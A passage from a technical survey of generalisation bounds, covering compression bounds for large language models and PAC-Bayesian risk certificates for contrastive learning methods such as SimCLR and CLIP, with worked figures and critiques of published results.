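The token-level guarantee is narrower than the document-level one. It covers only the contexts that occur in the training text, with the next token redrawn, so in principle a model could do well on all of them and still do badly on new ones. The paper responds that most contexts have many plausible next tokens, so a model can't do well just by memorising the one that appeared. It also reports a 97.9% correlation between the bounded quantity and accuracy on other tasks for GPT-2 models of several sizes, where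 the bounded quantity was approximated by using LLaMA2 to redraw the tokens. This is reassuring about ordinary models, but the theorem does not cover new documents.

### Bounds that improve with scale

Azuma's inequality allows for losses that vary across their whole range, although most tokens have losses far below the maximum. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, replaced it with an inequality that depends on the actual variation. For each context, they compare the observed loss with the expected loss under the model's own predictions, and compute a variation term $\Sigma$ from the differences. The improvement resembles the one from using the binary kl instead of the square-root form when the training loss is low.

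Let $N$ be the number of weights, $b$ the number of bits per weight after rounding and $D$ the number of training tokens. The complexity per token is $\mathcal C\approx Nb\ln2/D$, and in nats the bound adds

$$\mathcal C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}+\sqrt{2\,\mathcal C}+\text{(loss due to rounding)}$$

to the original model's training loss. The third term is the cost of smoothing. The complexity now multiplies $\ln V$ directly, while the 2024 bound multiplied a similar range by its square root.

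The paper considers compute-optimal models, which are trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. For such a model with three bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, it estimates that the bound adds 1.8 nats to a training loss of about 2. The 2024 inequality would add just over 3 nats. For comparison, guessing uniformly over the vocabulary gives a loss of 10.8 nats.

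Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound at four bits per weight on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, leaving out the largest because its rounding failed. The bound fell as the models grew, but most of what it adds to the training loss did not shrink, because $\mathcal C$ is constant when the bits per weight and tokens per weight are fixed. Only the variation and the rounding loss decreased. They also estimated how much information each model had absorbed from its data, which grew roughly as the square root of model size. Bounds based on this estimate were looser for the Pythia models but improved faster as the models grew.

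Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, turned this idea into an actual code with much shorter descriptions. They train a teacher model on real text and a student model on text that the student generates. The code works as follows:

1. A sender and a receiver start with identical students and a shared random seed, so both can produce the same numbered list of candidate batches of text from the student.
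2. The sender, who also has the teacher, picks a candidate by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random sample from the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits the candidate's number. This takes about $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P_t)$ bits, where $Q_t$ and $P_t$ are the teacher's and the student's distributions at step $t$.
4. Both train their students on that batch and repeat.

At the end, the receiver has the trained student without having seen the teacher or the data. When teacher and student nearly agree, a step adds very few bits, even if the text is unpredictable. The total also gives a PAC-Bayesian bound on the KL divergence. Let the prior be the distribution of students trained on samples from themselves, and the posterior the distribution of students trained on the teacher's samples. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between them is at most the expected sum of the divergences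 at each step.

For compute-optimal models, the code needs close to one bit per weight, or about 0.05 bits per training token. The two largest terms in Finzi and colleagues' bound add 2.03 nats at four bits per weight and 0.64 at one bit. Qiu and colleagues report the tightest bounds so far for models with billions of weights, better than four-bit rounding would give even if the rounding did not degrade the model. The bounds also tighten with scale, this time because the description grows more slowly than the data. At equal loss, larger models had much shorter codes than smaller ones. The same code predicts that models gradually overfit when they train on the same data several times.

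*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends compression bounds beyond pretraining to models that learn by attempting problems whose answers a program can check. In this setting, the data depend on the model's own behaviour, which violates the i.i.d. assumption. The paper relies on TinyLoRA, an extreme form of low-rank adaptation, to make the model's description short enough for a non-vacuous bound.

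### The certified model and the model in use

A compression bound covers the compressed model, which may be much worse than the one people use. Zhang and Louis make this criticism of the 2022 image bounds in *Position* (2025), their paper on fragile measures. The original networks have almost no training error, while the compressed ones have a lot. Zhang and Louis argue that such a bound measures the quality of the compression scheme rather than explaining why the original network generalises.

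The implied training errors support them. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network fits nearly all its training images, but the certified one misclassifies about a third. Compression could also hide a real defect. If a network has memorised some wrong labels and makes extra mistakes on new images as a result, compressing it to a kilobyte may erase the memorised labels, and the compressed network's bound then does not cover the original's extra mistakes. The bound does establish that the data contain a simple pattern that a network can find and that accounts for a certain level of accuracy.

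Zhang and Louis also observe that the KL divergence in these bounds hardly changes with the size of the training set. This seems less damaging, because the bound divides the divergence by the number of examples, and the description of a fixed pattern should not get longer when there are more examples of it.

Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression Based Bound for Non-Compressed Network*, tried to transfer the guarantee from the compressed network to the original. This requires bounding how much the two networks differ on new data, which is difficult because a naive bound again depends on the complexity of the full network. They obtained better rates by considering only pairs of networks that are already close, but Bazinet and colleagues note that the result contains constants that nobody can compute. Bazinet's method instead measures the disagreement on fresh data, with the compressed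 model as the surrogate.

For language models, the objection has weakened since 2023. SubLoRA more than doubled the loss of GPT-2 small, from 4.35 to 10.53 bits, whereas Finzi and colleagues estimate that rounding to three bits adds about 0.1 nats. Qiu's student also stays close to its teacher throughout training. But the certified model is still smoothed. The best $\alpha$ in the 2025 bound is about $\mathcal C/(1+\mathcal C)$, which is 0.12 at four bits per weight and 0.03 at one bit. About one in every 8 tokens sampled from the certified model would therefore be completely random at four bits, and one in every 30 at one bit. Nobody would use such a model, and the unsmoothed version has no bound on its log loss.

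The gap between the certified model and the one in use can be small when a short description is enough to rebuild a good model. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studies AI agents that do machine-learning research and repeatedly check their ideas on the same validation set, which risks overfitting to it. The agent must summarise its strategy in at most $B$ tokens, and a second agent builds a model from the summary, with no other information from the validation set. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are at most $V^{B+1}$ summaries, so the complexity term is $(B+1)\ln V$. For $B=100$, $V=50{,}000$ and 50,000 validation examples, the second model's true error rate is at most 10.5 percentage points above its validation error, with 95% confidence. The bound does not cover the first agent's model, but researchers can use the rebuilt model instead if it does equally well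 on the validation set.

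## From 2019: bounds for contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network on unlabelled data by comparing items with one another, so each item affects the losses of many others. The token-level bounds for language models rely on the order of the text, but this dependence has no order. The network turns an image into a list of numbers, called its representation. A contrastive loss is small when two views of the same image get similar representations and other images get dissimilar ones. A simple classifier trained on good representations needs far fewer labelled images than a network trained from scratch.

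### The SimCLR loss

A widely used method of this kind is SimCLR, from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. It makes two views of each image through random changes such as cropping and colour distortion. The network $f$ gives every view a representation of length 1, so the inner product of two representations is their cosine similarity, which lies between $-1$ and 1. Take a batch of $b$ pairs $(x_i,x_i^+)$. In a slightly simplified form, the loss of view $x_i$ is

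$$\ell_i=-\ln\frac{e^{f(x_i)\cdot f(x_i^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(x_i)\cdot f(x_i^+)/\tau}+\sum_{j\ne i}e^{f(x_i)\cdot f(x_j)/\tau}}.$$

This is the cross-entropy for picking the partner of $x_i$ from $b$ candidates, where the other $b-1$ candidates are the negatives. The loss is more sensitive to differences in similarity when the temperature $\tau$ is low. The full loss averages $\ell_i$ with the same expression for $x_i^+$, and then averages over the batch. The original version uses both views of every other image as negatives, giving $2(b-1)$ negatives.

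Cross-entropy has no upper limit in general, but here it has one because the representations have unit length. With $b=256$ and $\tau=0.5$, the loss is lowest when the partner has similarity 1 and all 255 negatives have similarity $-1$, and highest when these signs are reversed. It therefore lies between $\ln(1+255e^{-4})=1.74$ and $\ln(1+255e^{4})=9.54$. With the original 510 negatives, the limits are 2.34 and 10.23.

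A useful certificate has to fall in a narrower range, between 3.56 and 5.55. A network that gives every image the same representation has a loss of $\ln 256=5.55$, so a higher bound is uninformative. The average loss over a batch can't get near 1.74, because three or more vectors cannot all point in opposite directions to one another. The average similarity between different images in a batch is at least $-1/(b-1)$, and since the loss is convex in the similarities, its batch average is at least 3.56.

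Dependence between the terms of the training loss is a bigger obstacle than the range of the loss. McAllester's theorem also assumes that these terms are independent, but in SimCLR each image is a negative for every other image in its batch, so the terms within a batch depend on the same images.

### Bounds for independent tuples

The first generalisation bounds for contrastive learning avoided this problem by assumption. Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, suppose that the data come from unobserved classes. A similar pair $(x,x^+)$ consists of two independent draws from one class, and a negative $x^-$ is a draw from another randomly chosen class, which may happen to be the same one. The training set contains $m$ independent tuples of this kind. With one negative, the loss is a convex function $\ell$ of

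$$f(x)\cdot\left[f(x^+)-f(x^-)\right],$$

such as the logistic loss in bits.

This setting leads to a guarantee for classification. Replacing $f(x^+)$ and $f(x^-)$ by the averages of their classes cannot raise the expected loss, by Jensen's inequality. After the replacement, the loss is that of a "mean classifier", which compares $f(x)$ with the average representation of each class. If the negative comes from the same class as $x$, the two averages cancel and the loss is $\ell(0)=1$. Let $\kappa$ be the probability of such a collision. The mean classifier's average loss on two-class tasks is then at most

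$$\frac{L_{\text{con}}(f)-\kappa}{1-\kappa},$$

where $L_{\text{con}}$ is the contrastive risk. With 100 equally common classes $\kappa$ is 0.01, and the conversion costs almost nothing. In experiments on CIFAR-100, the mean classifier was right on 92.0% of images in two-class tasks after contrastive training, compared with 95.9% after ordinary supervised training.

Arora and colleagues bounded the contrastive risk using Rademacher complexity. In *PAC-Bayesian Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Nozawa, Germain and Guedj (2019) used Catoni's bound instead, which requires a loss between 0 and 1. Because the representations have limited length, the contrastive loss is bounded, so they could divide it by its maximum to meet this requirement. They then trained a Gaussian posterior by minimising the resulting bound, much as Dziugaite and Roy had done.

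Their numerical certificates cover a simpler quantity, the contrastive 0-1 risk. This is the probability that a negative has a larger inner product with $x$ than the partner $x^+$ does, and random guessing gives 0.5. They used CIFAR-100 and AUSLAN, a dataset of recorded sign-language movements, and built the similar pairs from class labels. They chose training settings either by the error on validation data or by the bound itself:

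| Dataset | Settings chosen by | KL divergence | Test risk | Certificate | Accuracy on two-class tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | validation | 30,894 | 0.197 | 0.718 | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | bound | 1,333 | 0.327 | 0.437 | 75.4% |
| AUSLAN | validation | 10,018 | 0.185 | 0.417 | 85.3% |
| AUSLAN | bound | 2,054 | 0.220 | 0.361 | 82.6% |

Nozawa and colleagues call all of these bounds non-vacuous because they are below 1, but the first does not guarantee better performance than guessing. On CIFAR-100, they obtained an informative bound only with a much worse representation.

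The independence assumption is also doubtful in these experiments. The certificate of 0.437 matches a calculation with 50,000 tuples, the same as the number of images available. Each tuple contains at least three images, so the tuples must share images. The images can form at most 16,666 disjoint triples, and with that sample size the same training risk and divergence would give a bound of 0.52. For AUSLAN, the 102,600 inputs are single time steps from only 2,280 recordings.

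### A bound that allows any dependence

Nozawa and colleagues also gave a bound that does not assume independence, based on work by Alquier and Guedj. It replaces the KL divergence with another measure of distance from the prior. In the version they used, this is the chi-squared divergence, defined by

$$\chi^2(Q\|P)+1=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P}\left[\left(\frac{Q(f)}{P(f)}\right)^2\right].$$

Let $G(f)$ be the gap between risk and training loss, and let $M$ be the average of $G(f)^2$ over both the prior and the samples. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average gap under $Q$ is at most the square root of $\chi^2(Q\|P)+1$ times the square root of the prior average of $G^2$. By Markov's inequality, that prior average is at most $M/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Hence, for all $Q$ at once,

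$$R(Q)\le\hat R(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{M}{\delta}\left(\chi^2(Q\|P)+1\right)}.$$

Any dependence between the examples affects only $M$, which one can bound if each example depends on only a few others.

The chi-squared bound is very loose. The confidence level enters as $1/\delta$ instead of $\ln 1/\delta$, so a union bound over prior widths multiplies the margin instead of adding a logarithm. Worse, $\chi^2(Q\|P)+1$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}$, so a KL divergence of 13 implies a chi-squared divergence above 440,000. In the experiments on time series, where neighbouring time steps formed the similar pairs, the lowest bound on the 0-1 risk was 2.23, although the test risk was about 0.10.

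### Whole batches as examples

A simpler valid approach is to treat each batch as one example. Different batches share no images, so their average losses are independent, and every bound for bounded losses applies to them. But 50,000 pairs in batches of 250 give only 200 independent units. With a KL divergence of 500, the right-hand side of the binary-kl bound is about 2.5, which makes the bound useless. With 50,000 independent examples, it would be about 0.01.

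This is wasteful because the pairs themselves are independent. Changing one pair alters 250 loss terms, but it should alter most of them only slightly. *Tight PAC-Bayesian Risk Certificates for Contrastive Learning* (Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) uses this observation in two ways. Its setting is also closer to SimCLR than Arora's is, because it requires only that the pairs be independent and lets the two views in a pair depend on each other in any way.

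### The first certificate: McDiarmid's inequality

McDiarmid's inequality generalises Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of independent inputs. If replacing any one of the $m$ inputs changes the function by at most $K/m$, the function differs from its mean by $x$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2mx^2/K^2}$. This is the same bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives for an average of $m$ independent losses with range $K$.

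To find $K$ for the SimCLR loss, replace one pair and add up the changes. In the replaced pair's own term, the numerator and the denominator can each change by a factor of $e^{2/\tau}$, so the loss changes by at most $4/\tau$. In each of the other $b-1$ terms of the batch, only one entry of the denominator changes, from $e^{-1/\tau}$ to $e^{1/\tau}$ at most. The remaining $b-1$ entries are all at least $e^{-1/\tau}$, so the logarithm changes by at most $\ln\frac{b-1+e^{2/\tau}}{b}$. Altogether,

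$$K=\frac4\tau+(b-1)\ln\frac{b-1+e^{2/\tau}}{b}.$$

The rest follows McAllester's proof, with $\mathbb{E}[e^{2(m-1)G^2/K^2}]\le2m$ as the limit on the exponential moment. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$ at once,

$$R(Q)\le\hat R(Q)+K\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{2(m-1)}}.$$

The sample size is now the number of pairs. The square-root bound for whole batches has nearly the same form, with the range of the loss times $\sqrt b$ in place of $K$. For batches of 250 the two compare as follows:

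| Temperature | $K$ | Range of the loss times $\sqrt{250}$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.3 | 63 |
| 0.7 | 21.5 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 123 |
| 0.2 | 1,138 | 245 |

McDiarmid's inequality makes the margin about six times smaller at $\tau=1$ but almost five times larger at $\tau=0.2$, because a single very similar image can then dominate the denominators of all the others. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that every other image starts out opposite to all the rest and that the new image is identical to each of them, which no set of three or more representations can satisfy.

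### The second certificate: Hoeffding's inequality

The other method replaces the sum over negatives with something that no longer depends on the rest of the batch. Write $S(x)$ for the sum of $e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_j)/\tau}$ over the $b-1$ negatives of $x$. For a fixed network and a fixed $x$, these are independent terms between $e^{-1/\tau}$ and $e^{1/\tau}$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that $S(x)$ exceeds its mean by more than

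$$\varepsilon=\left(e^{1/\tau}-e^{-1/\tau}\right)\sqrt{\frac{b-1}{2}\ln\frac1\eta}$$

to at most $\eta$, and the same holds for falling short of the mean. The derivation then has three steps:

1. In the loss, replace $S(x)$ by its mean plus $\varepsilon$. The new loss is at least the old one except with probability $\eta$, and it never exceeds $B=\frac1\tau+\ln(be^{1/\tau}+\varepsilon)$. So the true risk is at most the new risk plus $B\eta$.
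2. The new loss depends on one pair only, so its values on the $m$ pairs are independent. Divide by $B$ and apply the binary-kl bound.
3. Nobody can compute the mean of $S(x)$, so replace it by the observed sum plus another $\varepsilon$. This again works except on a small share of the examples. The expected share is at most $\eta$, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $\eta^{1-\alpha}$ with probability at most $\eta^\alpha$, for any chosen $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

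Let $\hat R'(Q)$ be the training loss with $2\varepsilon$ added to every denominator, let $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(q,c)$ be the largest $p$ with $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\le c$, and set $\eta=(\delta/2)^{1/\alpha}$. The result is

$$R(Q)\le B\left[\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\left(\frac{\hat R'(Q)}{B}+\eta^{1-\alpha},\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{4\sqrt m}{\delta}}{m}\right)+\eta\right].$$

(A few constants in the two published theorems differ from those in their proofs. The formulas here follow the proofs.)

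The complexity term is now as small as for independent examples, but the padding of $2\varepsilon$ raises the loss. With $b=250$, $\delta=0.04$ and $\alpha=0.4$, the padding is 164 at $\tau=1$ and about 10,400 at $\tau=0.2$. For comparison, the sum over 249 negatives is 249 if their similarities are all zero.

The third step also has a gap, because Markov's inequality covers one posterior fixed before seeing the data, whereas the theorem is stated for all posteriors at once. One repair is to treat the share of failures as a loss in $[0,1]$ and apply the binary-kl bound to it, with each whole batch as one example. In the CIFAR-10 experiment below, this limits the share to about 0.08 instead of 0.003, and adds roughly 0.6 to the certificate at $\tau=1$. A smaller $\eta$ reduces this addition but increases the padding.

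### The certificates for SimCLR

Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar trained a 7-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 3-layer one on MNIST. They used batches of 250 and one of the objectives of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. They learned the prior from 80% of the training data and computed the certificates on the other 20%, or 10,000 pairs in 40 batches for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the KL divergence was only about 13. Each certificate has a nominal confidence of 96%.

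| Data | Temperature | Test loss | Whole batches, binary kl | McDiarmid | Hoeffding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 4.95 | 7.16 | 5.20 | 5.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 4.64 | 7.67 | 5.33 | 5.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 4.26 | 8.25 | 6.27 | 5.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 2.71 | 9.95 | 43.78 | 6.22 |
| MNIST | 1 | 4.93 | 6.97 | 5.10 | 5.47 |
| MNIST | 0.7 | 4.66 | 7.01 | 5.09 | 5.38 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 4.31 | 7.26 | 5.73 | 5.37 |
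| MNIST | 0.2 | 2.86 | 8.11 | 36.03 | 6.01 |

The better of the two new certificates was always lower than the whole-batch bound, by about two to four nats. Catoni's bound for whole batches was at most about half a nat better than the binary-kl version. The bound of Nozawa and colleagues gave values between 20 and 48, even though van Elst and Ghoshdastidar replaced its chi-squared divergence with the much smaller KL divergence.

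Part of the advantage comes from a weak baseline. The whole-batch bounds divide the loss by its maximum without first subtracting its minimum. At $\tau=1$, no batch of 250 can have an average loss below 4.52. Rescaling the interval $[4.52, 7.52]$ to $[0, 1]$ would lower the whole-batch certificate for CIFAR-10 from 7.16 to about 6.3, which is still well above 5.20.

A constant representation has a loss of $\ln250=5.52$ at every temperature, so a certificate is informative only if it is below this value. The McDiarmid certificates at $\tau=1$ and $\tau=0.7$ are informative, and the one for CIFAR-10 at $\tau=1$ guarantees a little over half of the network's actual improvement over a constant representation. The Hoeffding certificates at $\tau=0.5$ are informative by small margins, and the gap in the proof is large enough to matter there. No certificates are informative at $\tau=0.2$, yet this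 temperature gave the best representation for CIFAR-10. A linear classifier trained on the network's features reached 72.8% accuracy at $\tau=0.2$ and 63.5% at $\tau=1$.

The earlier objection about held-out tests also applies, because the posterior has barely moved from the learned prior. For a single fixed network, McDiarmid's inequality alone would add 0.13 to the held-out loss at $\tau=1$, compared with about 0.37 for the PAC-Bayesian certificate.

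### The contrastive 0-1 risk

For SimCLR, the contrastive 0-1 risk is the probability that a view of another image is more similar to $x$ than $x$'s partner is. The SimCLR loss gives only a loose bound on this risk. If $k$ of the negatives are closer than the partner, the loss is at least $\ln(1+k)$, so the share of closer negatives is at most the loss divided by $\ln b$. For CIFAR-10 at $\tau=1$, this bound is 0.90 while the measured risk is 0.06, so a separate certificate for the risk is worthwhile.

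McDiarmid's inequality works well here because the temperature drops out. Replacing one pair changes its own term by at most 1 and each of the other $b-1$ terms by at most $1/(b-1)$, so $K=2$. The certificates for CIFAR-10 range from 0.129 at $\tau=1$ to 0.093 at $\tau=0.2$, against test risks of 0.060 and 0.020. The whole-batch bounds were between 0.42 and 0.54. The Hoeffding method gave 0.33 to 0.37, because its allowance for the negatives is 0.14 and enters twice. (The text of the paper says that the Hoeffding version is the tighter one here, but its tables show the opposite.)

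Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar, like Nozawa and colleagues, count an error only if the negative is strictly closer than the positive, so a network that gives every image the same representation has a risk of zero. Counting ties as errors would fix this, and the proofs would still work.

A third way of handling dependence gives a tighter certificate for this risk. Suppose a loss compares $N$ items at a time, and the training loss is its average over all tuples from $m$ items, which is called a U-statistic. Hoeffding showed that this equals an average over all orderings of the items, where each ordering is cut into $\lfloor m/N\rfloor$ disjoint tuples. The tuples within one ordering are independent. Since the exponential function is convex, Jensen's inequality bounds the exponential moment of the U-statistic by that of an average over $\lfloor m/N\rfloor$ independent tuples.

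This does not help with the SimCLR loss, because the tuple is a whole batch. But the contrastive 0-1 risk compares only two pairs at a time, and the same argument works inside each batch, so 10,000 pairs count as 5,000 independent examples. With the CIFAR-10 figures at $\tau=1$, the binary-kl bound then falls from 0.129 to about 0.085.

Meggison, Zhou and Kabán (2026), in *Self-Certified Deep Metric Learning with N-Tuple Losses*, built a training method on this kind of bound. Their tuples contain an anchor image, one positive and $N-2$ negatives, and the prediction is wrong if the positive is not the image most similar to the anchor. On CIFAR-10 with $N=3$, they report a certificate of 0.21 and a test error of 0.17. Their results for larger tuples cast doubt on the calculation:

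| Tuple size | Test error | Certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

For $N\ge4$ the certificates are below the measured errors, so they can't be valid upper bounds on the same quantity. One possible cause is that the researchers deliberately trained on difficult tuples, and the bound does not account for this.

### From the representation to a classifier

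People train representations to use them for other tasks, so a bound on the contrastive loss matters mainly if it also limits the loss of a classifier that uses them. The inequality from Arora and colleagues doesn't work for SimCLR, because its version for several negatives divides by the probability that no negative shares the class of $x$. With ten equally common classes and 249 negatives, that probability is $0.9^{249}$, about $4\times10^{-12}$.

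Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar adapt a later inequality by Bao, Nagano and Nozawa. Let $C$ be the number of classes, $\pi^*$ the share of the most common class, and $\mu_y$ the average representation of class $y$. Let $\sigma$ be the average distance between $f(x)$ and the mean of its class. The cross-entropy of the best linear classifier on the representation is at most

$$\frac\sigma\tau+R(f)+\Delta,\qquad\Delta=\ln\left(\frac{C^2\pi^*}{b-1}\cosh^2\frac1\tau\right),$$

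where $R(f)$ is the SimCLR risk. The proof starts from the contrastive loss and moves towards a classifier:

1. Drop the partner's term from the denominator, which can only lower the loss.
2. Replace the partner's representation by its class mean. This changes the average similarity by at most $\sigma$.
3. Replace each negative by its class mean. By Jensen's inequality this also lowers the loss.
4. Replace the sum over the randomly drawn classes of the negatives by a sum over all $C$ classes, at a cost of $\Delta$.

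The remaining expression is the cross-entropy of a linear classifier with weight vectors $\mu_c/\tau$, and the best classifier is at least as good.

The inequality assumes that augmentation preserves labels. A crop that shows only the sky behind an aeroplane may break this assumption. The proof also assumes that the classifier's inputs have the same distribution as the augmented views, but users normally classify unaltered images. $\sigma$ depends on the class labels, so unlabelled data are not enough to compute the bound.

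The term with $\sigma$ can't be dropped. A network could place the two views of each image close together but scatter the images of each class at random. Its contrastive loss would be nearly as low as possible, but a linear classifier could do no better than guessing on new images. *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) also notes that a low contrastive loss alone may not be enough. It bounds the downstream loss by the contrastive loss plus a multiple of an "internal discrepancy", without further assumptions on the data. Better alignment of the views and less variation within classes both reduce an upper bound on this discrepancy.

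At low temperatures $\Delta$ is large: with ten equally common classes and batches of 250, it is $-2.35$ at $\tau=1$ and 5.40 at $\tau=0.2$. Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar therefore add a second bound, which multiplies the first by $\tau$ and adds a term of about $\ln C$. On CIFAR-10 at $\tau=0.2$ this lowers the limit from 12.59 to 4.61. The limits for MNIST are 3.02, 3.76, 4.81 and 4.60 at the four temperatures from 1 down to 0.2.

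All of these are vacuous, because a linear classifier with all weights set to zero already achieves a cross-entropy of 2.30, the same as uniform guessing. Even a perfect representation would hardly help. If each class were mapped to its own point, with the ten points as far apart as possible, the first bound would be 2.25 at $\tau=1$, 2.64 at $\tau=0.7$ and 3.35 at $\tau=0.5$, although a linear classifier could achieve a cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero.

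The published classifier losses make the bounds look tighter than they probably are. On MNIST, a classifier with 97.8% accuracy has a reported cross-entropy of 1.48. This is almost exactly 1.46 plus the error rate, which is what one gets by mistakenly applying softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities) twice. With softmax applied once, the cross-entropy of such a classifier would usually be far lower.

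### Other objectives, and images with text

VICReg and Barlow Twins learn from pairs of views without using negatives. They instead constrain how the coordinates of the representation vary together, so the loss again depends on many examples jointly. *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of the Surrogate Relation between Joint Embedding and Supervised Downstream Losses* (Wasserer, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) derives PAC-Bayesian bounds for these two losses and for the spectral contrastive loss, and reports non-vacuous values on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also bounds the squared error of a downstream classifier by the training loss plus a measure of the effect of the augmentations, and describes this as the first such transfer bound for these losses that is computable in practice.

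Other recent work on dependent tuples measures complexity without a prior. *Generalization Analysis for Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning under Non-IID Settings* (2025) treats tuples formed from labelled images, where each image may appear in many tuples. For a class with $n_+$ images, $n_-$ images outside it and $k$ negatives per tuple, at most $\min(\lfloor n_+/2\rfloor,\lfloor n_-/k\rfloor)$ tuples can be independent. With 500 images in the class, 49,500 outside it and 249 negatives per tuple, this limit is 198, close to the 200 whole batches above. *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) likewise notes that a Hoeffding-type argument gives an effective sample size of the order of the number of images divided by $k$. *Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) instead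 addresses the size of the network. It uses covering numbers, which count the functions needed to approximate a whole class of functions, and obtains a dependence on the architecture similar to that for ordinary losses.

CLIP also uses contrastive learning to train an image network and a text network together on captioned images. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes the loss. For each image, the model must pick the right caption from those in the batch, and for each caption, the right image. The loss is the average of the two cross-entropies, computed from cosine similarities divided by a temperature.

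The McDiarmid certificate applies to this loss with the same $K$, provided the image–caption pairs are independent. As before, replacing one pair changes its own terms by at most $4/\tau$ and alters one entry in each of the other denominators. The certificate is again loose at low temperatures. With batches of 250 and $\tau=0.05$, $K$ is about 8,700. Even with a million pairs and a posterior equal to the prior, the certificate would add about 26 nats at 95% confidence, while a constant representation has a loss of 5.52.

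Classifying images with a trained CLIP model is an easier case for these bounds. The model compares an image with a text description of each class, so the loss no longer depends on other images. *Prompt Tuning for CLIP on the Pretrained Manifold* (2026) shows that the cross-entropy is at most $\ln C+2s$, where $s$ is the factor that multiplies the cosine similarities. The paper uses this limit to derive a covering-number bound, but the limit also means that every PAC-Bayesian bound for bounded losses applies without clipping. With ten classes the limit is 4.3 at $s=1$ and 202 at $s=100$, so the loss of a sharp classifier again has a wide range.
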